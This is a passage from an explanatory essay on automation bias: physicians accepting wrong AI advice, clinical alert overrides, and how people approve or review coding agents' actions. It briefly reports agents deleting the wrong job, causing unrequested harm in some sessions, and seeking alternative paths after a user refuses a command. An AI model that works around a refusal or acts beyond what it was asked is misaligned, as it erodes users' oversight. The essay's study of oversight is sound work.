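| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

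When the drug worked, the physicians' own choices made the labels look true. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To find out that the labels were wrong, a physician would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. But by following the advice, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

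The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment. On average, they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of those recover anyway, but they still rated a useless drug at 47 out of 100 for that group. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without medical training, so medical training did not remove it.

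Physicians' beliefs about the AI's reliability and their feelings about AI in general made no significant difference to how often they treated patients. This is some evidence against the view that automation bias is mainly a matter of trust, although the questionnaires measured only attitudes that people were willing to report.

The task was artificial in that the physicians knew only a patient's label, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested, and their training encourages them to follow these unless they have a strong reason not to. These physicians might have paid more attention to the outcomes if they had been using an experimental system or had been able to consult a patient's history.

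### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Language models give reasons for their answers, and the reasons can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

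Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those with advice that contained errors averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half the advice in the flawed set was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the physicians with flawed advice scored only about 62% on the other three. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better alone. Advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than anyone should tolerate in a working system, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice but not how often physicians would receive it in practice.

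Romeo and Conti discuss three experiments, including one with 124 police officers, that point to confirmation bias rather than automation bias. Participants tended to accept advice that matched what they already believed and to doubt the rest. Reviewers who do this still let errors through, but mainly errors they would have made themselves.

### Making people judge first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before they can rely on the AI's answer. The usual method is to make them commit to their own answer first. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people choosing ingredient substitutes for meals. They also tried showing the AI's suggestion only on request and showing it after a wait.

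Romeo and Conti report that people in the forcing conditions followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation or a note on its uncertainty. Both groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so the improvement did not come from rejecting everything. People liked the forcing designs less, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from them.

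The heart-sound study found no such benefit. In the last block, when all the advice was wrong, participants who had to judge first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that making people judge first does harm. The result does suggest that any protective effect was small or absent.

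The difference may come from the tasks. Forcing gives a person an answer of her own, but when the AI disagrees, she still needs a reason to prefer hers. Someone comparing ingredients can look at them again and reason about which is better. A physician who replays a faint heart sound hears the same sound, and the 96% figure is still a reason to doubt her answer.

People who answer before seeing advice can also benefit less from it when it is good. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American clinicians on diagnosing written cases, using a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The last two figures do not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first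 did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. The AI alone averaged 87%, so there were few AI errors for answering first to guard against.

In this trial, when clinicians judged first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But a second opinion from an AI is less useful than it appears if the AI has already seen the first one. The clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, which was supposed to analyze the cases independently. In a sample of cases, its analysis unexpectedly contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

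A more selective approach is to show people which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric rating and a coloured traffic light based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The case-by-case cue seems more likely to have helped, since it gives physicians a reason to trust their own judgment on a particular case. But a green light on wrong advice could also make them more likely to accept it.

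### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, refers to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to stay aware of this tendency. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

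The experiments give only modest support to the idea that knowing AI can err protects people from its mistakes. Kupfer's participants checked more when they knew the AI could err, but the physicians in Pakistan became less accurate when given wrong advice, even after 20 hours of training. Being able to override the AI is little help to people who don't notice that anything is wrong, and most of the heart-sound participants didn't notice.

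As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

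## Why people override most alerts

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them, even though people often accept wrong advice from machines. Researchers commonly blame alert fatigue, but another possible explanation is that doctors are usually right to dismiss the warnings.

### From rule to click

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how allergy alerts work at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Suppose a doctor there orders codeine for a patient whose record lists an allergy to morphine. Codeine isn't on the patient's allergy list, but the software's drug database puts it in the same class as morphine, so an alert interrupts the order. The doctor can agree with the alert or override it by picking a reason from a list, such as "Essential therapy, will take precautions".

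Only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts in 2023 involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. Many of the recorded allergies were also mild. Among the overridden alerts, about 31% of the recorded reactions were nausea and vomiting, and 3% were anaphylaxis, which can be fatal.

A doctor may fail to read an alert, misread it, or understand it and then click the wrong button. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) traced these paths in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that neither overriding an alert nor cancelling the order is safe in itself. An override can lead to good treatment, and cancelling can be a medication error if the doctor gives up the right drug because of a false alert.

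### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1% of drug orders are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent on 90% of the safe ones (its *specificity*). Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those trigger an alert. But 990 of the 9,900 safe orders trigger one too, so only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or about 8%, are true. In general,

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

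where prevalence is the share of orders that are dangerous. A doctor with perfect judgement would override 92% of these alerts.

| Per 10,000 orders | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Sensitivity of 99% | 99 | 990 | 9% |
| Specificity of 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Prevalence of 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |

There are 99 safe orders for every dangerous one, so the share of alerts that are correct depends mostly on how often safe orders trigger false alerts. Catching more of the dangerous orders barely changes that share.

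Obeying every alert could be worse than having none. Doctors would fix 90 dangerous orders but needlessly change 990 safe ones. If one in ten of the needless changes left a patient with worse treatment, the doctors would add 99 errors while removing 90.

Real alerts appear to be more accurate than this. In two early studies that van der Sijs and colleagues cover, reviewers judged 36.5% and 39% of alerts to be false. Part of the difference probably comes from the definition of "true". Van der Sijs's team counts an alert as true if it is correct and current for the patient, but such an alert may still be useless to a doctor who knows about the interaction and is already monitoring for it.

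### How often people override

Papers often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. This range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs's team, who found 17 relevant papers, nine of them with figures. Later reviews sometimes credit the range to the wrong authors. The lower end matches the override rate for allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital, which rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. The upper end matches the rate for medium-severity interaction alerts in Boston primary care.

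The range leaves out some lower figures. Doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of serious overdose alerts. Doctors in a Montreal study overrode 35% of interaction alerts, and van der Sijs and colleagues attributed that rate to how the study had sorted its alerts. The range therefore describes particular kinds of alert in a few places more than 20 years ago.

A newer meta-analysis of drug-interaction alerts, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), found an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Hospital clinicians in Birmingham overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

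The number of alerts can be very large. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

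### A blood-pressure alert that doctors mostly overrode

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed a single alert for a year in 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. It recommended starting a blood-pressure drug or changing the dose, with the order already ticked. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it.

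| Response | Alerts | Share of 1,243 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 23% |
| Override: will review chart | 188 | 15% |
| Override: will discuss with patient | 179 | 14% |
| Override: will order a different dose | 11 | 1% |
| Override: other | 81 | 7% |
| Defer to next visit | 182 | 15% |
| Accept (the remainder) | 319 | 26% |

In 650 of the 742 overrides, doctors gave a reason for postponing the decision without rejecting the advice. This makes sense because the alert appeared when they had just opened the chart and may not yet have spoken to the patient or taken a new reading. One wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early." Even doctors who accepted the alert signed only about a third of the drug orders they had placed through it.

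The alert still worked. Samal's team randomly assigned doctors to see it or not, and 49.9% of patients in the alert group received an order in line with the advice, compared with 34.6% in the other group. Blood pressure also fell significantly more in the alert group. Many doctors apparently read the alert, dismissed it and acted on it later in the visit. Bates and colleagues once proposed, without explaining the figure, that no alert should have an override rate above 40%, a rule that would have eliminated this alert.

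Doctors later cancelled eight of the drug orders they had accepted and gave "error" as the reason. Patients had reported the problem in four of these cases. One had never taken losartan, a blood-pressure drug, but found it on a medication list, and the doctor replied that the order might have been a misunderstanding. Samal and colleagues think the doctors signed these orders by mistake, which is easier to do when the software has already ticked the box.

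### When an override is a mistake

Researchers check whether an override was right by having experts review the patient's chart against written criteria. Nanji and colleagues did this for US outpatients, using alerts from 2009 to 2011. The first two columns below come from a table in Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides the experts judged inappropriate.

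| Kind of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, as a share of all alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose too high for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

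Doctors overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts at almost the same rate. By the experts' standard, they were wrong about more than two-thirds of the kidney alerts but only one in 16 of the allergy alerts, a difference that override rates alone would not show.

The standard experts use to judge overrides is uncertain. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in American primary care over the same three years, with the same override rate of 60%. Its reviewers judged 68% of a sample of overrides appropriate, while Nanji's judged 12% appropriate. The 68% sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so its figure should, if anything, have been lower. Within each study, two reviewers usually agree closely about the same case. But across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of interaction-alert overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0%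 to 95%. Reviewers who share a set of criteria will agree with each other even if another hospital's criteria would reverse their judgment. For example, they must decide whether a doctor who wrote "will monitor" has done enough or has to show that the monitoring took place.

Harm to patients would be a firmer test, but O'Sullivan's team found that only five of 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes. In three early studies that van der Sijs and colleagues summarise, adverse events followed between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of those studies also assessed whether the events were preventable, and found that preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. Most overrides therefore led to no detected harm, though a rate of 0.8% would still mean 800 preventable adverse events for every 100,000 overrides.

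Inappropriate overrides appear to be much more dangerous than overrides in general. Masud and colleagues cite research linking them to a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event. Poly and colleagues list five studies in which such overrides increased adverse events. But one of the five is the allergy study in which van der Sijs's team reports no preventable events, so the list seems to overstate how consistent the evidence is.

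Following an alert can also hurt patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies and finds that alerts improved prescribing in almost all of them. But an alert that made it nearly impossible to order the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic delayed urgent treatment for four patients. At another hospital, surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

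### Overload, repetition or good judgement

Alert fatigue could arise in at least two ways. One is *overload*, in which a clinician gets so many uninformative alerts that they may lack the time or concentration to pick out the important ones. This explanation suggests removing useless alerts. The other is *desensitization*, in which a clinician may respond less to an alert they have seen many times, even if they get few others. That suggests changing how the familiar alert looks.

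Ancker's team studied how clinicians responded to more than 1.2 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

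The 30% figure implies that extra reminders achieve very little. The median clinician received about three per visit. If a fourth cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, clinicians would accept slightly fewer reminders in total (2.8 times the old rate, down from 3 times). However, the figure comes from a comparison between clinicians, not an experiment, and those with more reminders may have had sicker patients, for whom routine advice fits less well.

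The evidence for desensitization was weak. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, perhaps because more patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere late in the season. Later data on another kind of alert also give little evidence of desensitization. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 40% of them in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024.

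Some evidence does support desensitization. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Responses to allergy alerts in Boston also declined over five years. Neither result shows whether doctors grew bored with the alerts or learned that they were seldom useful. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, but the evidence for overload is stronger. In one study described by Ancker's team, the only factor linked to *inappropriate* overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that appeared at the same time.

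Both explanations assume a lapse in attention. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, reject treating overrides as a synonym for fatigue. A clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, it came at the wrong moment or she knows of an exception. Clinicians overrode 60% of the painkiller alerts when the patient had taken a drug of this type before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. People too tired to read alerts would not produce such a gap. The overrides may still have been wrong, since earlier use does not prove that a drug is safe for someone who breaks it down slowly.

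Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition of alert fatigue and found one, which used the number of alerts. They argue that fatigue would be more plausible if people overrode every kind of alert at a similar rate. Override rates among Nanji's doctors ranged from 24% to 85% by type of alert, but the Birmingham clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. Physicians in Birmingham told Masud's team that they often anticipate an alert and select a meaningless reason for overriding it. This looks like habit, although it may have begun as a reasonable response, since in 70% of the alerts the patient had already received the drug.

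Ray's team proposes a stricter test for alert fatigue, which requires a sustained fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. By this test, a doctor who correctly dismisses 95 false alerts out of 100 shows no fatigue, but she would if she began to miss the true ones. Applying the test requires experts to judge responses repeatedly, and only three of the 22 reviews reported even one assessment of whether overrides were appropriate.

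People who feel less tired of alerts may still ignore them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Bedside alarms and security alerts

Intensive-care monitors also produce many false alarms. Unlike prescribing alerts, their alarms come from a sensor on the patient, may require action within seconds, and continue whether or not anyone is ordering a drug. Xie and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to manage the two kinds of alert separately. They are most alike in how staff respond to them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of monitors on ordinary wards, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting. Staff ignored alarms and in some cases deliberately disabled them.

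Real problems are even rarer for analysts who watch computer networks for intrusions. Suppose one logged event in 100,000 belongs to an attack, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless events. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are then real. Analysts can sort these alerts in a queue, but a prescribing alert interrupts someone in the middle of other work, as does a request to approve an AI agent's action.

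### Removing faulty alerts

A few faulty alerts can account for many of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides in six months. One warned doctors that nobody had verified the patient's home medications. It fired whenever a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it, and doctors took no action on 299,523 of its 303,166 appearances. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because the patient's general problem list included an entry such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else.

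The override rate can fall after such a clean-up even if people pay no more attention to alerts. Ancker's team mentions a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists had been accepting seven of every 100 alerts. If the hospital removed 50 that they would have overridden, and they still accepted the same seven, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. They would still benefit from having half as many interruptions.

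Turning off alerts because staff often override them is risky. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked doctors and pharmacists about turning off commonly overridden drug interaction alerts hospital-wide. They concluded that this would be hard to do safely, because doctors differ in what they know about drugs and departments differ in what they routinely monitor. For example, a surgeon may not know about an interaction that a heart specialist finds obvious.

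A narrower approach is to suppress alerts for drugs that the patient seems to tolerate. Masud and colleagues estimate that the Birmingham hospital could do this for 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts. The lower figure counts only patients who received the drug after someone recorded the allergy. Even that is indirect evidence, because a record that a nurse gave the drug does not show that the patient had no reaction.

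### Ranking alerts and asking for reasons

Many systems rank alerts by severity and interrupt more forcefully for the most severe ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a specialist hospital whose system has three alert levels. The system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1.0% at the reminder level (517 interceptions from 52,146 alerts). The level itself explains only part of the difference, because more severe problems get higher levels. Moving an alert down to the reminder level is close to switching it off, though it still takes up space on the screen.

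Severity labels alone may not be enough to prevent overrides. In the Boston primary care study that van der Sijs's team reviewed, doctors overrode 89% of high-level interaction alerts and 85% of low-level ones. Forcing people to comply works better but leaves no room for exceptions, which delayed treatment for four patients.

Requiring a reason is a milder way to slow people down. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* (Almanaa, 2024) describes a 2014 study in which unnecessary repeat CT scans fell once doctors had to justify overriding a warning about them. With drug alerts, the reasons are often worthless. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (AHRQ PSNet, 2011) reports that 53% of providers in a 2007 study of critical interaction alerts gave no clinical justification. The doctors in Samal's study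 were required to choose a reason but could avoid doing so by clicking "remind me next visit". Requiring a reason probably helps most when alerts are rare enough for people to stop and think, and when someone reads the answers.

### Letting a model decide which alerts to show

A machine-learning model could in principle predict which alerts are useful and hide the rest, but the evidence is still thin. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026) note that single-site studies dominate research on AI in decision support, and they call for larger trials that measure adverse drug events.

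Past overrides are the easiest data to get, but a model trained on them would learn to hide whatever doctors ignore. With Nanji's data, it would rate kidney alerts and allergy alerts as about equally dispensable, and would suppress warnings that experts thought doctors should have followed. Expert judgements or patient outcomes would be better training data, but they are expensive and, as the conflicting verdicts on interaction alerts show, not always consistent.

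Even a good filter hides some true alerts. Suppose one removes 80% of the false alerts in the earlier example and 10% of the true ones. The total falls from 1,080 to 279, and the share that is true rises from 8% to 29%. But nine more dangerous orders now pass without a warning, and doctors may take the lack of a warning to mean that an order is safe. If doctors heeded half of the 90 true alerts before filtering, they stopped 45 dangerous orders. To stop as many afterward, they must heed about 56% of the remaining 81. A hospital can check whether they do by still showing a random sample of the alerts that the filter would hide, and having experts review what happens when alerts are shown and when they are hidden.

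## Approving and checking an agent's actions

A coding agent writes and changes software by running commands on its user's computer. Commands can delete files or publish private data, so coding agents often ask for permission before running one. A user who clicks past this prompt accepts the agent's action, unlike a prescriber who clicks past an alert and so rejects the software's advice.

### How a permission prompt works

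Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs to run a project's tests. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the user sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and a question asking whether to proceed. She can approve the command, approve it and stop further questions about similar commands, or refuse it. She can also attach a comment. If she refuses with a comment, the agent treats the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues the task. This is the closest the prompt comes to letting her edit the step. If she refuses without a comment, the agent normally stops.

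In manual mode, commands that only read, such as listing the files in a folder, normally run without a prompt. When a user picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, the software saves a rule that also covers later sessions on the same project, so her later prompts depend on what she has already approved. Manual mode was the default until August 2026. New interactive sessions now usually start in auto mode. Anthropic explains that in this mode a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user.

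A command's effects can be hard to predict from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on one line. This gives the user less information than a preview of the proposed file changes or a plan in ordinary sentences.

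Other commands are easy to read but wrong for reasons the command doesn't show. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. To catch that mistake, the user would have to notice the name in the command and remember that their job had a different name.

Users often don't look at the command at all. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports in both groups. Incident reports leave out cases where review worked, so they can't show how often it fails.

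### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had earlier reported 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

An approval rate alone, like an override rate, can't show how well people review commands. If 1% of commands are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and one who approves 97% is rejecting some correct ones.

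Other figures from Anthropic make the 3% refusal rate look even lower. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. The rules remove many routine commands from the count, and the sessions without prompts probably belong to less cautious users, so both should raise the refusal rate among the remaining prompts. If the rate is still only 3%, either Claude Code seldom proposes a bad command or people seldom notice when it does.

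Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a far higher share than for commands. Anthropic offers this as evidence that users scrutinize plans more closely. But rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to ask for a change. Anthropic's documentation describes two options for approving a plan and one for rejecting it, "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to do differently. A user who wants to change only one step may therefore be counted as rejecting the plan.

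Users are also more likely to have opinions about a plan than about individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer may well object to a plan that adds a feature she didn't ask for, but she is less likely to care which options the agent uses when it runs a test.

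A user could reject 39% of plans and only 3% of commands even if she paid equal attention to both. If she noticed 90% of the unwanted steps of either kind, those rates would mean that about 43% of the plans and 3.3% of the commands were unwanted, which is plausible. People may still read plans more carefully, since sentences are easier to follow than shell commands. To find out, researchers would have to plant comparable errors in plans and commands and count how many errors people catch in each. In its published test, Anthropic planted errors only in permission prompts.

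### One dangerous command among routine ones

For that test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode's automated check.

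The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The rest of this table can be calculated from these totals and how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also reports.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

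Testers added almost nothing to the automated check. If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands that the check missed.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the alert fatigue that hospitals worry about, but each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If the timing was random, the number of earlier prompts is the most likely cause of the difference. If not, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest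 from the start.

Fatigue can't be the main explanation in any case. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command.

Developers at work might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer who knows her project might also spot a command that doesn't belong. But the testers may have been helped by knowing they were being evaluated, and the swapped commands were clearly dangerous, so they were easier to notice than a mistake like deleting a job whose name resembles the right one. With over a thousand testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is how well the result applies to ordinary work. If developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the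 testers did, they would still miss about 59%.

Anthropic published the result in an announcement that argued for making auto mode the default. The comparison with the automated check also depends on which dangerous commands the study used. The announcement doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so it gives no damage rate for human review. Wrongly refusing a command probably does little harm, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. But this flexibility also makes correct refusals less effective. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal.

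Data from real work are consistent with the test. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and developers may prefer manual approval for risky work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

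The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice seems to conflict with a refusal rate of 13.6%. It makes sense if people read much more carefully when they expect a serious decision than when they are halfway through a routine session. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A prompt could help by making the serious decisions stand out, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo each action.

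### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users tend to approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that many experienced users now watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean they have given up oversight.

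Part of the increase in interruptions may only reflect a change in how users stop the agent. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a request, which could count as a refusal and not an interruption, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. As for the increase in automatic approval, *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

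Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These figures don't measure whether the interruptions improved the work.

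Interrupting works only if the user notices in time or can undo the damage. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions on its public API are irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). If these actions were spread randomly across tasks, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of task, and most are presumably what the user wanted.

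### Reading the log afterwards

Some people would rather leave an agent alone and check its work when it has finished. They can read its *trace*, a log of its plan, actions and stated reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology firm and were somewhat familiar with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans.

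In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once and often ended up with wrong results. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten searches for tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none worked out the right answer. Another participant believed an incorrect trace, which showed three items in the cart when the browser had added only two.

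The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart tends not to show when a step in a sensible process was done badly.

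For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. The new display showed a green tick, a question mark or a red cross beside each requirement, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report their results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

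g = c × (average with new display − average with old display) / standard deviation

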